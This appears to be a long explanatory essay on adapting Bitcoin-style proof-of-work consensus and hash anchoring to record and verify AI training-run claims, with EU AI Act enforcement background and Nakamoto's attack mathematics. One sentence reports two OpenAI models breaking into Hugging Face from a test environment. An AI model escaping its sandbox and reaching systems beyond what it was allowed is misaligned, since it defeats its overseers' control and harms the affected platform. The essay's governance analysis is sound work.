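# Proof-of-work consensus as a model for verifying AI training-run claims

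## Training-run claims and the problem of a shared record

Proof-of-work consensus lets computers that do not trust one another keep a single ordered record without anyone in charge. Bitcoin, the digital currency launched in 2009, uses it to record payments. Participants called miners spend computing power on puzzles, and that work determines which version of the record the others accept. Verification of AI training runs is a newer and less settled subject. It concerns how the developer of a large AI model could show a regulator, a rival or a foreign government what it trained, on what data and with how much computing power ("compute"), when they have no reason to take its word. Proof-of-work is relevant because claims about training runs need to be recorded where all parties can see them and none can quietly change them, and Bitcoin already keeps such a record among strangers, some of them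 malicious.

Interest in verifying training-run claims is partly diplomatic. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examine agreements in which one party, the prover, tries to show that it is complying and another, the verifier, assesses the evidence in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Some governments want to start that effort. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the European Union has backed a Finnish and Norwegian initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries have signed, while the United States resists international rules.

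### What a developer may claim about a run

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a training run is the computation that sets them. The run starts from initial weights, often random ones. At each step the computer takes a batch of data, measures the model's error on it, works out how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on cryptographic checks for language models, writes the step in a form that, without a few settings, reads:

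θₜ₊₁ = Opt(θₜ, ∇L(θₜ; xₜ))

Here θₜ stands for the weights after t steps, xₜ for the batch, L for the error, ∇L for its gradient (the direction in which the error grows fastest) and Opt for the rule that updates the weights. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, shows how large a training run can be. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts its training at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic additions and multiplications) on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Published cost estimates for a run of this size range from $60 million to $120 million.

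A developer can make honest or dishonest claims about each part of this process. The amount of compute matters most in current law. Claims about data may concern what was included or what was left out. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give one example, a promise that a public classifier would flag less than a set fraction of the training data. Claims about procedure concern the kind of training, such as a claim that the run included no reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs.

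Starting weights need a separate claim because they can reflect compute used outside the run. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways to get around a compute threshold. One is to train a model below the threshold and enlarge it afterwards, and another is to transfer a larger model's abilities into a new model. A verifier who saw only the last run would see one that used little compute.

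Dates matter when a rule requires something to be done by a certain time. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes a possible scheme in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the companies that rent out compute would check the notification before granting access. Under such a rule, a run would be lawful only if the notice came first, and a date supplied only by the developer would not prove that it did.

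The remaining claim, that the developer carried out no other large run, is much harder to support, because a developer can supply weights, data and logs only for a run that happened. Harack and colleagues list this "asymmetric burden of proof" among the difficulties of the field. A verifier has to learn where the relevant chips are and what they were running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accordingly treats showing that known compute is not running a large training job as a separate policy goal. The regime that Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes compute accounting, which means showing that the declared work explains all the capacity of the known chips. Verification is harder still when the developer never releases the model, since outsiders then have no product to examine. Andrš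 (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that such a model may still fall under European law.

### Who checks these claims now

For the most part, nobody verifies training-run claims. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times that many. Developers of models above the threshold must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe the threshold as still in force in the spring of 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published in August by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports on amendments to the Act. These delay the rules on high-risk systems and add a prohibition on certain sexual content, but do not change the threshold.

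Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand technical documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. The fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler 2026, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

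These powers deter false reports more than they expose them. The documents that the Commission can demand come from the developer, and an inspector could infer a finished model's training compute only roughly from an evaluation of its capabilities. Much still depends on voluntary disclosure. OpenAI confirmed that July that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment, and Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

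Requirements are weaker in the US and Britain. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, but it was revoked in January 2025. The British AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. Ansari compared the US, British and EU systems in April 2026 and found that none had an independent technical way to confirm that a reported compute figure was accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant run. The Commission has gained new powers since then, but they do not provide a way to measure a run's compute directly.

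### Agreement among parties who may lie

Suppose five developers, A to E, hold 35, 25, 20, 12 and 8 per cent of frontier compute, the chips capable of training the largest models. Any of them might lie. They and their governments want a single shared record of large training runs, but there is no outsider all five would trust to keep it.

Computer scientists have studied this situation since the late 1970s, and they illustrate it with a story about Byzantine generals. Several generals surround a fortress and must all attack or all retreat, because a partial attack would end in a rout. They can communicate only by messenger, and some of them are traitors. Suppose four generals favor attack, four favor retreat, and the ninth is a traitor. The traitor can send "attack" to the first group and "retreat" to the second. Each group then counts five votes for its own plan and acts on it, and the army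 splits. A Byzantine fault is a failure in which a participant may do anything, including lying and telling different parties different things. Developer B commits one if it tells A that its latest run took 8 × 10²⁴ operations and tells C that the run took 2 × 10²⁵.

A consensus protocol is a set of rules that lets separate computers agree on the same ordered record even if some of them are faulty. The order matters as well as the content, because a notice filed before a training run may contain the same words as one filed after it. Many of these protocols work by voting and tolerate only a limited share of faulty computers.

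Voting requires a way to count the voters. If anyone can join under an invented name, E can register a thousand participants and outvote the other four developers with only 8 per cent of the compute, which is called a Sybil attack. One defence is to make the system permissioned, which limits it to a fixed list of known members. The other is to leave it permissionless, open to unknown participants who come and go, and to tie influence to something that costs money to obtain. Bitcoin's longest-chain protocol does the second, using computing power. The choice affects how much influence each developer has, since E has the same say as A in a vote by heads, but A outweighs C and D together in a vote by compute.

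The record cannot hold the training runs themselves, whatever the rules of agreement. One copy of the weights of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, and few developers would want to publish their weights or data anyway. A hash function solves the size problem by turning data of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash, and changing even a single weight produces a completely different one.

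Publishing such a hash commits the developer to the data without revealing them, and anyone who later receives the data can recompute the hash and compare. If the data are easy to guess, an outsider could hash every plausible guess and look for a match. To prevent this, the developer mixes a secret random number into the data before hashing and later discloses both together.

A verifier will often want to see a single item, such as one document from the training set. To allow this, the developer hashes each document, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash is left, the Merkle root. To show later that a document belongs to the set, the developer discloses it along with one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. A set of a billion documents has about 30 levels, so the proof takes up less than a kilobyte, and the contents of the other documents stay private.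 The proof shows that the document was among those hashed, but not that the developer trained on them.

### Four requirements

The five developers need four things from a verification system, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

They need to agree on one record, so that B cannot give A and C different figures. The record must be permanent, so that C cannot replace this year's filing if it comes under suspicion next year. Each entry must be true, because D might record a run at 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold, when it took 3 × 10²⁵. The record must also be complete, because A might report two runs accurately and leave out a third.

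Consensus addresses only agreement and permanence, because the generals' goal was to act alike. If D sends everybody the same false figure, the protocol has no Byzantine inconsistency to resolve. All five developers then hold that figure at the same position in the record, and D's lie is permanent. The record also omits A's third run, because no message about it ever entered the system.

Bitcoin avoids most of this difficulty because a bitcoin payment is itself an entry in the record. Any participant can check earlier entries to see whether the payer received the coins and has not already spent them. Honest participants use this check as a validity rule, a test that an entry must pass before they accept it. A training run takes place in a data centre, and earlier entries do not show what the chips there did. Any validity rule for training runs must therefore use evidence from outside the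 record, which is the weak point of the analogy with money.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a data-market ledger containing a Merkle root of the training documents, a commitment to the initial weights and a further commitment at each step or checkpoint. According to the paper, checks on this ledger establish the integrity of the recorded evidence, but not that the training was executed correctly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that, without an independent witness, a trainer could fabricate a consistent set of commitments for "phantom computations" that never ran.

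A record can likewise be true without being complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that taps a cluster's network traffic and stores evidence of it for later checks on what the cluster computed. The paper treats preventing undeclared compute as a separate goal, "fully outside of the scope" of the design. A device on A's declared cluster could document two runs in full but would not record a third on chips that A never declared.

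### What the published proposals ask for

Proposals for verifying training runs mostly address whether claims are true, with some attention to completeness and surprisingly little to the record itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a zero-knowledge protocol, which proves a statement without revealing the data behind it. The trainer posts Merkle roots to a "public ledger" before and during the run, but the paper doesn't specify who keeps the ledger or what stops the keeper from altering it. Its glossary defines a "bulletin board" as an append-only public log or ordering service, without explaining how to achieve those properties.

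Other designs do not use a ledger. The main protocol of *zkLLMPoT* certifies how a finished model scores on an auditor's test sequences. The trainer sends its commitment to the weights directly to the auditor, who reveals the sequences only after receiving it. Ansari describes an earlier scheme by Yonadav Shavit in which software on the chips periodically saves snapshots of the weights and stores their hashes or sends them to a server the verifier trusts.

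This is enough for a single verifier, which keeps its own copy that the trainer cannot change. It works less well when there are several verifiers who distrust one another, as there would be under a treaty. If developer A reports to its own government and developer B to another, each government must take the other's word for what the files contain, and either developer could give different commitments to different inspectors. A shared record is useful here, but there is no obvious party to keep it.

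Some proposals in this literature use blockchains. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking a provider that trains a model for the model's owner, the provider posts commitments to a blockchain, and a committee then inspects randomly chosen stretches of the run. The paper assumes that nobody can alter what is on the chain and that most of the committee is honest. A blockchain appears only once among the 20 governance mechanisms in Ansari's taxonomy, in a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues for a global chip registry, which would track hardware rather than training runs.

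None of these governance proposals relies on mining, and no other known proposal does. The case for proof of work as a model for training-run records therefore has to start from Bitcoin's protocol, and in particular from the property that entries stay unchanged once they are on the chain, which *OVIG* assumes outright.

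## How the longest chain reaches agreement, and what it guarantees

Entries on Bitcoin's chain stay unchanged because anyone who wants to replace one must redo the work that other miners have added since, faster than they add more. An entry's safety depends on the attacker's share of the computing power, how fast messages travel, and how long readers wait before relying on the entry. Nakamoto proposed the design in *Bitcoin* in 2008 for a currency that would need no bank.

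### From one block to the next

Suppose developer B wants to give notice that it is about to start a large training run. It writes a short entry containing a commitment to its plans, signs it and sends it to every miner it can reach, and those miners pass it on. Each miner checks the entries it receives against the validity rule and gathers those that pass into a block. The block begins with a header of about 80 bytes, which contains the Merkle root of the entries, the hash of the previous block and the nonce, a number the miner can choose freely.

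To complete the block, the miner hashes the header and reads the result as a number. If the number is below a fixed target, the block is complete. If not, the miner changes the nonce and hashes again. Nobody can predict what a given nonce will produce, so the miner can do no better than keep trying. SHA-256 outputs have 256 bits, so with a target T each attempt succeeds with probability T/2²⁵⁶. Halving the target doubles the average number of attempts, but checking a successful nonce takes a moment whatever the target. Such a nonce is called a proof of work, and the rate at which a miner can make attempts is its hash power.

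A miner who finds a solution broadcasts the block at once. The others check the solution and every entry. If they find no fault, they start on a new block whose header contains the hash of this one, which is the only way they signal acceptance. These hashes make old entries hard to change. If B altered its notice later, the Merkle root of that block would change, and so would the block's hash, so the next header would no longer match. B would have to solve the puzzle again for that block and every block after it.

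Under the longest-chain rule, honest miners extend the valid chain that contains the most work, which is usually the one with the most blocks. Two miners sometimes finish blocks at nearly the same moment. Each of the others then works on whichever block reached it first and keeps the second in reserve. Eventually a miner extends one of the two, and everyone moves to that branch. A reorganisation occurs when a competing branch replaces the last blocks of the accepted chain. Any entry that appeared only in the abandoned blocks must again wait to be included in a block. Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, cited a measurement of about one accidental split in every 60 blocks. Splits were rare because a block took seconds to spread and ten minutes to find.

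Bitcoin's software keeps the interval between blocks near ten minutes by adjusting the target. Every 2,016 blocks, or roughly two weeks, it compares the time stamps in the blocks with the intended pace. If miners have doubled their hash power, blocks have been arriving every five minutes, and the software halves the target. The miner who produces each block receives new coins and the fees that users attached to their entries.

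### Why work can take the place of identity

Besides invented names, voting in an open system faces two obstacles that Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023) describe in *Permissionless Consensus*. Nobody knows how many participants exist, and participants may stop and start at any time. A rule that two-thirds of the members must agree therefore has no clear meaning.

Nakamoto proposed weighting participants by computation, or "one-CPU-one-vote", so a participant gains no influence over the record by inventing names. Suppose developer E, with 8 per cent of the hash power, splits its machines evenly among a thousand invented names. Each name has a thousandth of E's hash power. Together they find only the blocks that E would have found under its own name, and a name with no machine behind it finds none.

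Each block is more like a lottery draw than a vote. A miner's chance of winning equals its share of the hash power, and earlier draws don't affect later ones. A miner with 35 per cent of the hash power will find about 50 of a day's 144 blocks, and now and then it will find five in a row. Most of the mathematics of Bitcoin's security concerns such runs.

Proof of work also lets a miner that was offline for a month choose a chain without trusting anyone who was present. The miner downloads the competing chains, adds up the work in each and chooses the one with the most.

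Suppose the five developers are the only miners and their hash power is proportional to their compute. (Real Bitcoin miners use chips that only hash, so a developer's share of hash power could differ a good deal from its share of compute.) Developer A then has 35 per cent of the hash power, and the other four together have 65 per cent.

### The private-chain race

Suppose A has filed a notice and later wants to remove it. A secretly mines a new branch from the block before the one that holds the notice, and includes a different notice or none. If this branch becomes longer than the public chain, A publishes it. Honest miners then adopt it under the longest-chain rule, and the original notice drops out of the record. In the monetary version of this attack, a buyer pays, collects the goods and then replaces the payment with one to itself.

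If A wins, it can replace its own entries and push other people's back into the queue. It still cannot forge B's signature, and honest miners will not build on a block with an invalid entry, no matter how long the branch is.

Nakamoto calculated A's chances in two steps. Let q be the probability that the attacker finds the next block and p = 1 − q the probability that the honest miners do. If the attacker is z blocks behind, the problem is the one that mathematicians call the gambler's ruin, in which a player with unlimited credit tries to get back to zero. When q is smaller than p, the attacker ever draws level with probability

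(q/p)ᶻ

and when q is equal or larger it is certain to. For A, q/p is 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54, so from ten blocks behind it would catch up about once in 500 attempts.

In practice the attacker is rarely as far behind as the public chain suggests, because it was mining too while the honest miners added their z blocks. Nakamoto assumed that those blocks took the average time to find. The number of blocks that the attacker has hidden by then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of rare independent events, with mean m = zq/p. The attacker's overall chance of success is then

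P = 1 − Σ (mᵏe⁻ᵐ / k!) × (1 − (q/p)ᶻ⁻ᵏ), with k running from 0 to z.

Each term in the sum is the probability that the attacker has k hidden blocks, multiplied by the probability that it never closes the remaining gap of z − k blocks.

Nakamoto then calculated how many blocks must follow an entry's own block before P falls below 0.1 per cent. It takes 5 blocks if the attacker has 10 per cent of the hash power, 41 with 35 per cent and 340 with 45 per cent.

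These figures are somewhat too low. Bitcoin Magazine's *How Satoshi Messed Up His Math* credits Meni Rosenfeld with explaining in 2012 that luck affects honest miners' speed too. If their z blocks take unusually long, the attacker has more time to mine in secret. An exact calculation that allows for this raises every figure, especially for strong attackers.

| Attacker's share of hash power | Blocks to wait, 2008 figure | Blocks to wait, exact figure | Average time for the exact figure |
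|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 6 | 1 hour |
| 15% | 8 | 9 | 1½ hours |
| 20% | 11 | 13 | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 25% | 15 | 20 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 30% | 24 | 32 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| 35% | 41 | 58 | 9 hours 40 minutes |
| 40% | 89 | 133 | 22 hours |
| 45% | 340 | 539 | 3 days 18 hours |

A verifier relying on A's notice would use the 35 per cent row. By the 2008 figure, it would wait about seven hours, for 41 blocks after the notice's own. This is 42 confirmations, since the usual count includes the notice's block. By the exact figure, it would wait nearly ten hours. Many Bitcoin users accept six blocks, but at that depth A would still have about a 30 per cent chance of removing its notice. A ten-hour wait hardly matters for a training run that lasts for months, though it would be a nuisance in a shop.

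One of Nakamoto's precautions is hard to copy here. The person receiving a payment creates a new key and gives it to the payer only shortly before the payment, so that the payer cannot mine a rival branch in advance and pay when that branch is well ahead. Nobody has that role when a developer files a notice. A knows long beforehand what it will file and what it would prefer to have filed. It could mine in secret until it was, for example, five blocks ahead of the public chain, and only then send the notice. With 35 per cent of the hash power, it could expect such a lead several times a week. The figures in the table are calculated without any such lead, so they understate the risk from a developer that chooses when to file. The verifier could reduce the risk by setting the filing hour itself and announcing it shortly beforehand.

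In another respect, a filing is safer than a payment. A verifier that saved a copy of A's signed notice still has it after the reorganisation, whereas a merchant who has shipped the goods can't recover the money by remembering the payment. The people at risk are those who consult the chain later, because they accept the longest chain as the record of what happened while they were away.

### From one attack to a general guarantee

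Nakamoto analysed only one attack. An attacker might instead send different blocks to different honest miners so that they waste work on competing branches. *The Bitcoin Backbone Protocol* (Garay, Kiayias and Leonardos, 2024; first version 2015) sets out to prove guarantees that hold whatever the attacker does. Its model assumes n participants with equal hash power, of whom the attacker controls t, and divides time into rounds long enough for every honest message to arrive.

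Three properties of the longest-chain protocol have been proved. Common prefix means that if an honest participant removes the last k blocks from its chain, the remaining blocks are the beginning of every honest participant's chain, both then and later. Chain growth means that over any sufficiently long period, an honest participant's chain lengthens at least at a certain rate. Chain quality means that in any sufficiently long stretch of an honest participant's chain, at least a certain fraction of the blocks come from honest miners. Each property can fail, but the probability falls exponentially as k, the period or the stretch increases.

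Users of a record care about two consequences, which Garay and colleagues call persistence and liveness. Persistence means that once B's notice is more than k blocks deep in one honest participant's chain, every honest participant will have it permanently at the same position. This follows from common prefix. Liveness means that B's notice will eventually get that deep. Chain growth ensures that new blocks keep coming, and chain quality ensures that an honest miner makes at least one of them before long. That miner includes the notice, and further growth buries it under k more blocks, so A can delay the notice but not keep it out permanently.

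Common prefix is the hardest of the properties to prove. The proof relies on counting the rounds in which exactly one honest participant solves the puzzle. Everyone hears of that participant's block before the next round, so no honest participant will ever make another block at the same height. If two long branches survive side by side, one of them must therefore contain an attacker's block at the height of each such honest block. The attacker needs at least one block for every round in which an honest participant succeeded alone, and over a long stretch a weaker attacker cannot find enough blocks.

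This argument works only if honest participants seldom succeed in the same round. Garay and colleagues use f for the probability that at least one of them succeeds in a given round, and estimate that f is between 2 and 3 per cent for Bitcoin if messages take up to 20 seconds. The attacker must have less than 1 − 3f times the honest miners' hash power. With f at 3 per cent, the proof covers attackers with up to about 47.6 per cent of the total.

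Chain quality allows an attacker a larger share of the blocks than its share of the hash power. Its share of the blocks can be as high as t/(n − t), which is its hash power divided by that of the honest miners. For A this is 0.35/0.65, or 54 per cent, so a developer with about a third of the hash power could, in the worst case, write more than half of the record.

### How much network delay costs

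For some years it was unclear where the true limit lay between the 47.6 per cent that this proof covers and the 50 per cent that Nakamoto had in mind. Dembo, Tse and colleagues found it in *Everything is a Race and Nakamoto Always Wins* (2020). Let b be the attacker's share of the hash power, L the rate at which all miners together find blocks, and D the longest time a block takes to reach every honest miner.

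Honest miners find blocks at the rate (1 − b)L, but some of these are wasted. For up to D seconds after one miner extends the chain, the others may not have heard, and any block they find in that time only duplicates the same height. Each new level of the chain therefore takes D seconds to spread and then, on average, another 1/((1 − b)L) seconds to find. In the worst case the honest chain grows at the rate (1 − b)L / (1 + (1 − b)LD). The attacker works alone and wastes nothing, so its private branch grows at the rate bL. The two keep pace when

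b = (1 − b) / (1 + (1 − b)LD).

Below this value of b the chain is secure, and above it the private race succeeds. (The formula applies when there are many small honest miners. A few large ones waste less work, because each hears of its own blocks immediately.)

The product LD is the number of blocks that miners find, on average, during one network delay. Zhou, Xiao and Qin (2026), in *Security Limits of Mining Before Validation in Nakamoto Consensus*, give the solution in a form that is easier to compute:

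b = 2 / (2 + LD + √(4 + (LD)²)).

With a delay of ten seconds, a block every ten minutes gives an LD of 1/60 and a threshold of about 49.8 per cent. A block every ten seconds gives an LD of 1 and a threshold of about 38.2 per cent. Faster blocks therefore confirm entries sooner but make the chain less secure. A and D together have 47 per cent of the hash power, which would not be enough to break a chain with ten-minute blocks. If the developers chose 40-second blocks instead, the threshold would be 46.9 per cent, and A and D could rewrite the record. Since nobody needs to register a training run within seconds, there is little reason to take that risk. Zhou and colleagues show that the threshold can fall further when miners build on blocks before they have finished checking them, which matters for entries that take a long time to check.

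Surprisingly, no cleverer attack does better than the private race. An attacker could keep several secret branches, publish some blocks early, show a block to half the honest miners before the rest, and change its plan as its luck changed. Dembo and colleagues cover all of these attacks at once by drawing every block, public or secret, as one large tree and cutting it into pieces. Each piece starts at an honest block and contains the attacker's blocks that descend from it with no other honest block in between. Every piece is then a private branch racing against the honest miners from its own starting point.

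Each of the attacker's blocks can belong to only one piece, because the puzzle solution covers the hash of the previous block and is invalid anywhere else in the tree. So no piece can grow faster than a single branch that gets all of the attacker's mining power. The honest growth rate in the formula already accounts for the worst slowdown the attacker can cause by delaying messages. If a single private branch would fall behind on average, then all the pieces fall behind.

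The simpler case with no delay shows why the attacker gains nothing by spreading its blocks around. Without delay, honest miners never make two blocks at the same height. If an elaborate attack removes a block that was k deep, there must be two branches of at least k blocks, and at each height at most one of the two blocks is honest. The attacker must therefore have found at least k blocks, and at least as many as the honest miners have. If it had put those blocks in one hidden branch, it could have removed the same block by the plain private race.

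Dembo and colleagues use the same approach to explain why waiting helps. If the attacker is below the threshold, every so often an honest miner finds a block that none of the earlier pieces ever overtakes, and everything up to that block is permanent. Nobody can identify such a block, because whether it qualifies depends on everything that happens afterwards. But such blocks are frequent enough that a long stretch of chain almost certainly contains one.

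This proof establishes how strong an attacker must be to win in the long run. It does not show that the private race is always the attacker's best choice, and Dembo and colleagues found a counterexample when messages take time to arrive. The waiting times in the table above are calculated for the private race alone, without network delay, so a careful verifier would wait longer.

### Selfish mining and filing deadlines

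An attacker too weak to rewrite old entries can still interfere with new ones. Eyal and Sirer showed that a miner can earn a larger share of the blocks than its share of the hash power by publishing blocks late, a strategy they called selfish mining. Bitcoin's users had long assumed this was impossible.

Suppose A finds a block and tells nobody. It starts on the next one while the honest miners are still extending the old chain. If A finds a second block before they find their first, it is two ahead and fairly safe. It keeps mining in secret until its lead shrinks to one block, then publishes everything. Its branch is longer, so the honest miners switch to it and discard the blocks they found in the meantime.

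If instead the others find a block while A is only one ahead, A publishes its hidden block immediately and there are two branches of equal length. Some fraction g of the honest miners hear of A's block first and work on it, which gives A a fair chance of keeping it. A loses some blocks through this strategy, but the honest miners lose proportionally more. For a selfish miner with a share a of the hash power, Eyal and Sirer calculated the resulting share of the blocks in the chain:

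R = [a(1 − a)²(4a + g(1 − 2a)) − a³] / [1 − a(1 + (2 − a)a)].

Selfish mining pays when R is larger than a, which requires a to exceed (1 − g)/(3 − 2g). If the honest miners always hear of each other's blocks first, g is 0 and the threshold is one third. If they split evenly between the two branches, g is one half and the threshold is one quarter. If A's blocks always arrive first, g is 1 and a miner of any size gains. In 2013, Eyal and Sirer thought that Bitcoin was close to this last case, because a selfish miner could fill the network with fake participants that relay its blocks quickly but do no mining. They proposed that miners choose at random between branches of equal length, which would fix the threshold at one quarter.

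With 35 per cent of the hash power, A is above the one-third threshold, so it would gain from selfish mining whatever the value of g. It would get 36.7 per cent of the blocks if g is 0, 41.6 per cent if g is one half and 46.6 per cent if g is 1. To reach the 54 per cent that Garay and colleagues allow for, A would have to use a variant in which it releases one hidden block each time the others find one, and it would have to win nearly every tie. Selfish mining is easy to disguise, since a miner can publish its blocks under different addresses. The mining group Qubic attempted it against the currency Monero in 2025.

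Selfish mining on a currency's chain mainly takes income away from other miners, but on a chain of training-run records it would affect the records' dates. Suppose a treaty requires developers to have a notice on the chain by midnight, and E sends its notice at eleven. Even if everybody is honest, the chance that no miner finds a block within the hour is 0.25 per cent. If A leaves E's notice out of its own blocks, E depends on the other 65 per cent of the hash power. Its average wait rises to 15 minutes, and the chance that it misses midnight rises to 2 per cent.

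Selfish mining makes E's problem worse. E's notice might enter a block at 11.40, drop out when A publishes a hidden branch at 11.50, and return in a new block at 12.10. Anyone who checked the chain a year later would find a late filing, although E had sent the notice on time and seen it recorded.

The chain's evidence is therefore one-sided. A notice in an early, deeply buried block must have existed by the time miners built on that block, but a notice that first appears after the deadline does not show that the developer was late. A fair rule would allow a margin before treating a missing notice as a breach. A day would be ample, because against an attacker of A's size, honest miners supply at least 46 per cent of the blocks in the long run, or about one every 22 minutes.

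A rule tied to the start of training would work better than one tied to the calendar. If developers may not begin a run until the notice has, say, 60 confirmations, E waits until it does. Interference by A would leave E's chips idle for some hours, but it could not make E's notice late.

### What the guarantees assume

All of these results assume an upper limit on how long messages take. The miners do not have to know the limit, but it must be short compared with the time between blocks. Suppose that a dispute or a damaged cable cuts A and B off from the other three developers for two days. Each group keeps mining and builds its own chain. When the connection returns, A and B's chain will almost certainly contain more work, because they have 60 per cent of the hash power. C, D and E then switch to that chain, and every notice they filed in those two days goes back to waiting, even though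 none of the five developers has broken a rule.

No equally open protocol can avoid this difficulty. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that if participants can come and go, and messages can be delayed by an unknown amount, no protocol can reach agreement with high probability, even if every participant is honest. A participant that hears nothing from the others cannot tell whether they have left or their messages are delayed. If it waits for them, it may wait forever, and if it goes ahead, it may contradict them. This is a practical worry where governments can interrupt each other's communications.

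The second assumption is that honest miners always have most of the hash power. A and B together have 60 per cent. If they joined forces to erase a day-old notice, they would start 144 blocks behind and gain one block on the others every 50 minutes, so they would need about five days to catch up. Miners who hold a majority only briefly can therefore do limited damage to old entries, but those who keep it can eventually replace anything in the record and keep out any entry they dislike.

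"Honest" miners here must be well-intentioned and run software that applies the same validity rule. In March 2013, a bug split Bitcoin's chain. Eyal and Sirer recount that the split ended because the two largest groups of miners manually abandoned one of the branches.

It is also unclear why miners would stay honest. Nakamoto argued that an attacker with a majority of the computing power would gain more by collecting new coins than by undermining the currency that held its wealth. Garay and colleagues note that their theorems do not establish that miners have an incentive to follow the protocol. A developer trying to hide a treaty breach may care very little about the value of some coins.

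An entry never becomes strictly final. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that in a fully open system, a deterministic protocol cannot guarantee reaching a decision, even if the faulty participants control a tiny share of the resources and do nothing worse than delay messages or stop. An open system must therefore accept some probability of error. The theorem of Dembo and colleagues covers each entry separately, and they note that it cannot extend to an entire record that grows for ever.

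The 0.1 per cent risk in Nakamoto's table therefore applies to each attempt. If A tried to remove a thousand separate notices, with a 0.1 per cent chance each time, it would more likely than not succeed at least once. Verifiers who need records to last for decades should choose a lower figure. Against an attacker with 35 per cent of the hash power, each further tenfold reduction in risk takes about 24 more blocks, or four hours.

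## Writing commitments to a training run into an existing chain

The five developers do not need their own chain, because they could write to Bitcoin's and leave the mining to others. Anchoring means placing a commitment in a public chain so that anyone can later check that the data existed by a certain time. It is cheap and needs nobody's permission. Its value as evidence depends on the rules around it, mainly on what a developer must commit to and where verifiers will look for the commitment.

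### One run from start to finish

Suppose developer B is about to spend 90 days training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Every six hours, B will save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and the optimizer's running averages. This divides the run into 360 intervals, each ending in a checkpoint.

Before the run starts, B hashes each training document and combines the hashes into a Merkle root. It also hashes the training code, including the settings and the rule that fixes the order of the data. For the initial weights, B can use the method that *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* applies to a very small model, which is to write the weights in a fixed order, round them to eight decimal places, add a random number and take the SHA-256 hash. Rounding helps because the same calculation can give slightly different results, and so different hashes, on two computers. B could instead hash the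 exact file if it keeps that file.

The same recipe hashes the documents without adding a random number. B should not copy this omission, because a Merkle proof for one document discloses the hash of its neighbour, and an outsider could then test guesses about the neighbour's contents.

B writes the results into an opening record with fixed fields for the run's number, the dataset root, the code hash, the commitment to the initial weights and the planned compute. The hash of this record is h₀. After each interval k, B computes

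hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, k, cₖ, dₖ)

Here H is SHA-256, cₖ is the commitment to the new checkpoint and dₖ is the Merkle root of the batches that B used during the interval. Each hash depends on the one before it, so B cannot replace checkpoint 100 later without changing every hash from h₁₀₀ to h₃₆₀.

B anchors each hash immediately after computing it. A Bitcoin payment can carry a little arbitrary data in an output that nobody can spend. *Catena* (Tomescu and Devadas, 2017) gave the limit as 80 bytes, and a SHA-256 hash needs only 32. Miners check the payment as usual and ignore the data. B's proof consists of the payment, the block header, and the Merkle path from the payment to the root in that header. Such a payment took up 235 bytes and cost about 12 US cents in November 2016. At that price, all 361 hashes would cost about $43. Fees vary with demand, but they are negligible beside a run that costs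 tens of millions of dollars.

| Stage | What B hashes | What anyone can see | What B keeps to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Documents, code, initial weights, planned compute | One 32-byte hash and its date | The files and the random numbers |
| Every six hours | The checkpoint and the batches used | Another 32-byte hash and its date | The weights, the running averages and the batches |
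| Audit | Nothing new | Which intervals the auditor must check | Everything outside those intervals |

B also has to store the data it hashed. Each copy of the weights takes 810 gigabytes, so the weights from 360 checkpoints fill about 290 terabytes, and the running averages need more. If B deletes a checkpoint, its hash remains on the chain but nobody can check anything against it, so the rules would have to treat missing data as a failed audit.

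The dates may themselves be sensitive. A rival who knows which payments are B's can see when the run started, whether it paused and when it ended. B could hide this by anchoring a hash every six hours, whether or not it is training anything.

### What an anchor proves

Timestamping of digital documents is older than Bitcoin. A simple timestamping service adds the date to a document's hash and signs the two together. Customers must trust the service completely, because it can sign a false date, as can anyone who steals its key. In 1991 the cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed that the service link its timestamps by including in each one the hash of the one before. Nobody could then insert a document into the middle of the sequence. The service could still rebuild the whole sequence unless outsiders held part of it, so a company that used the method printed a hash in the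 *New York Times* every week. Bitcoin's mining serves the same purpose, because anyone rebuilding the sequence would have to repeat the miners' work.

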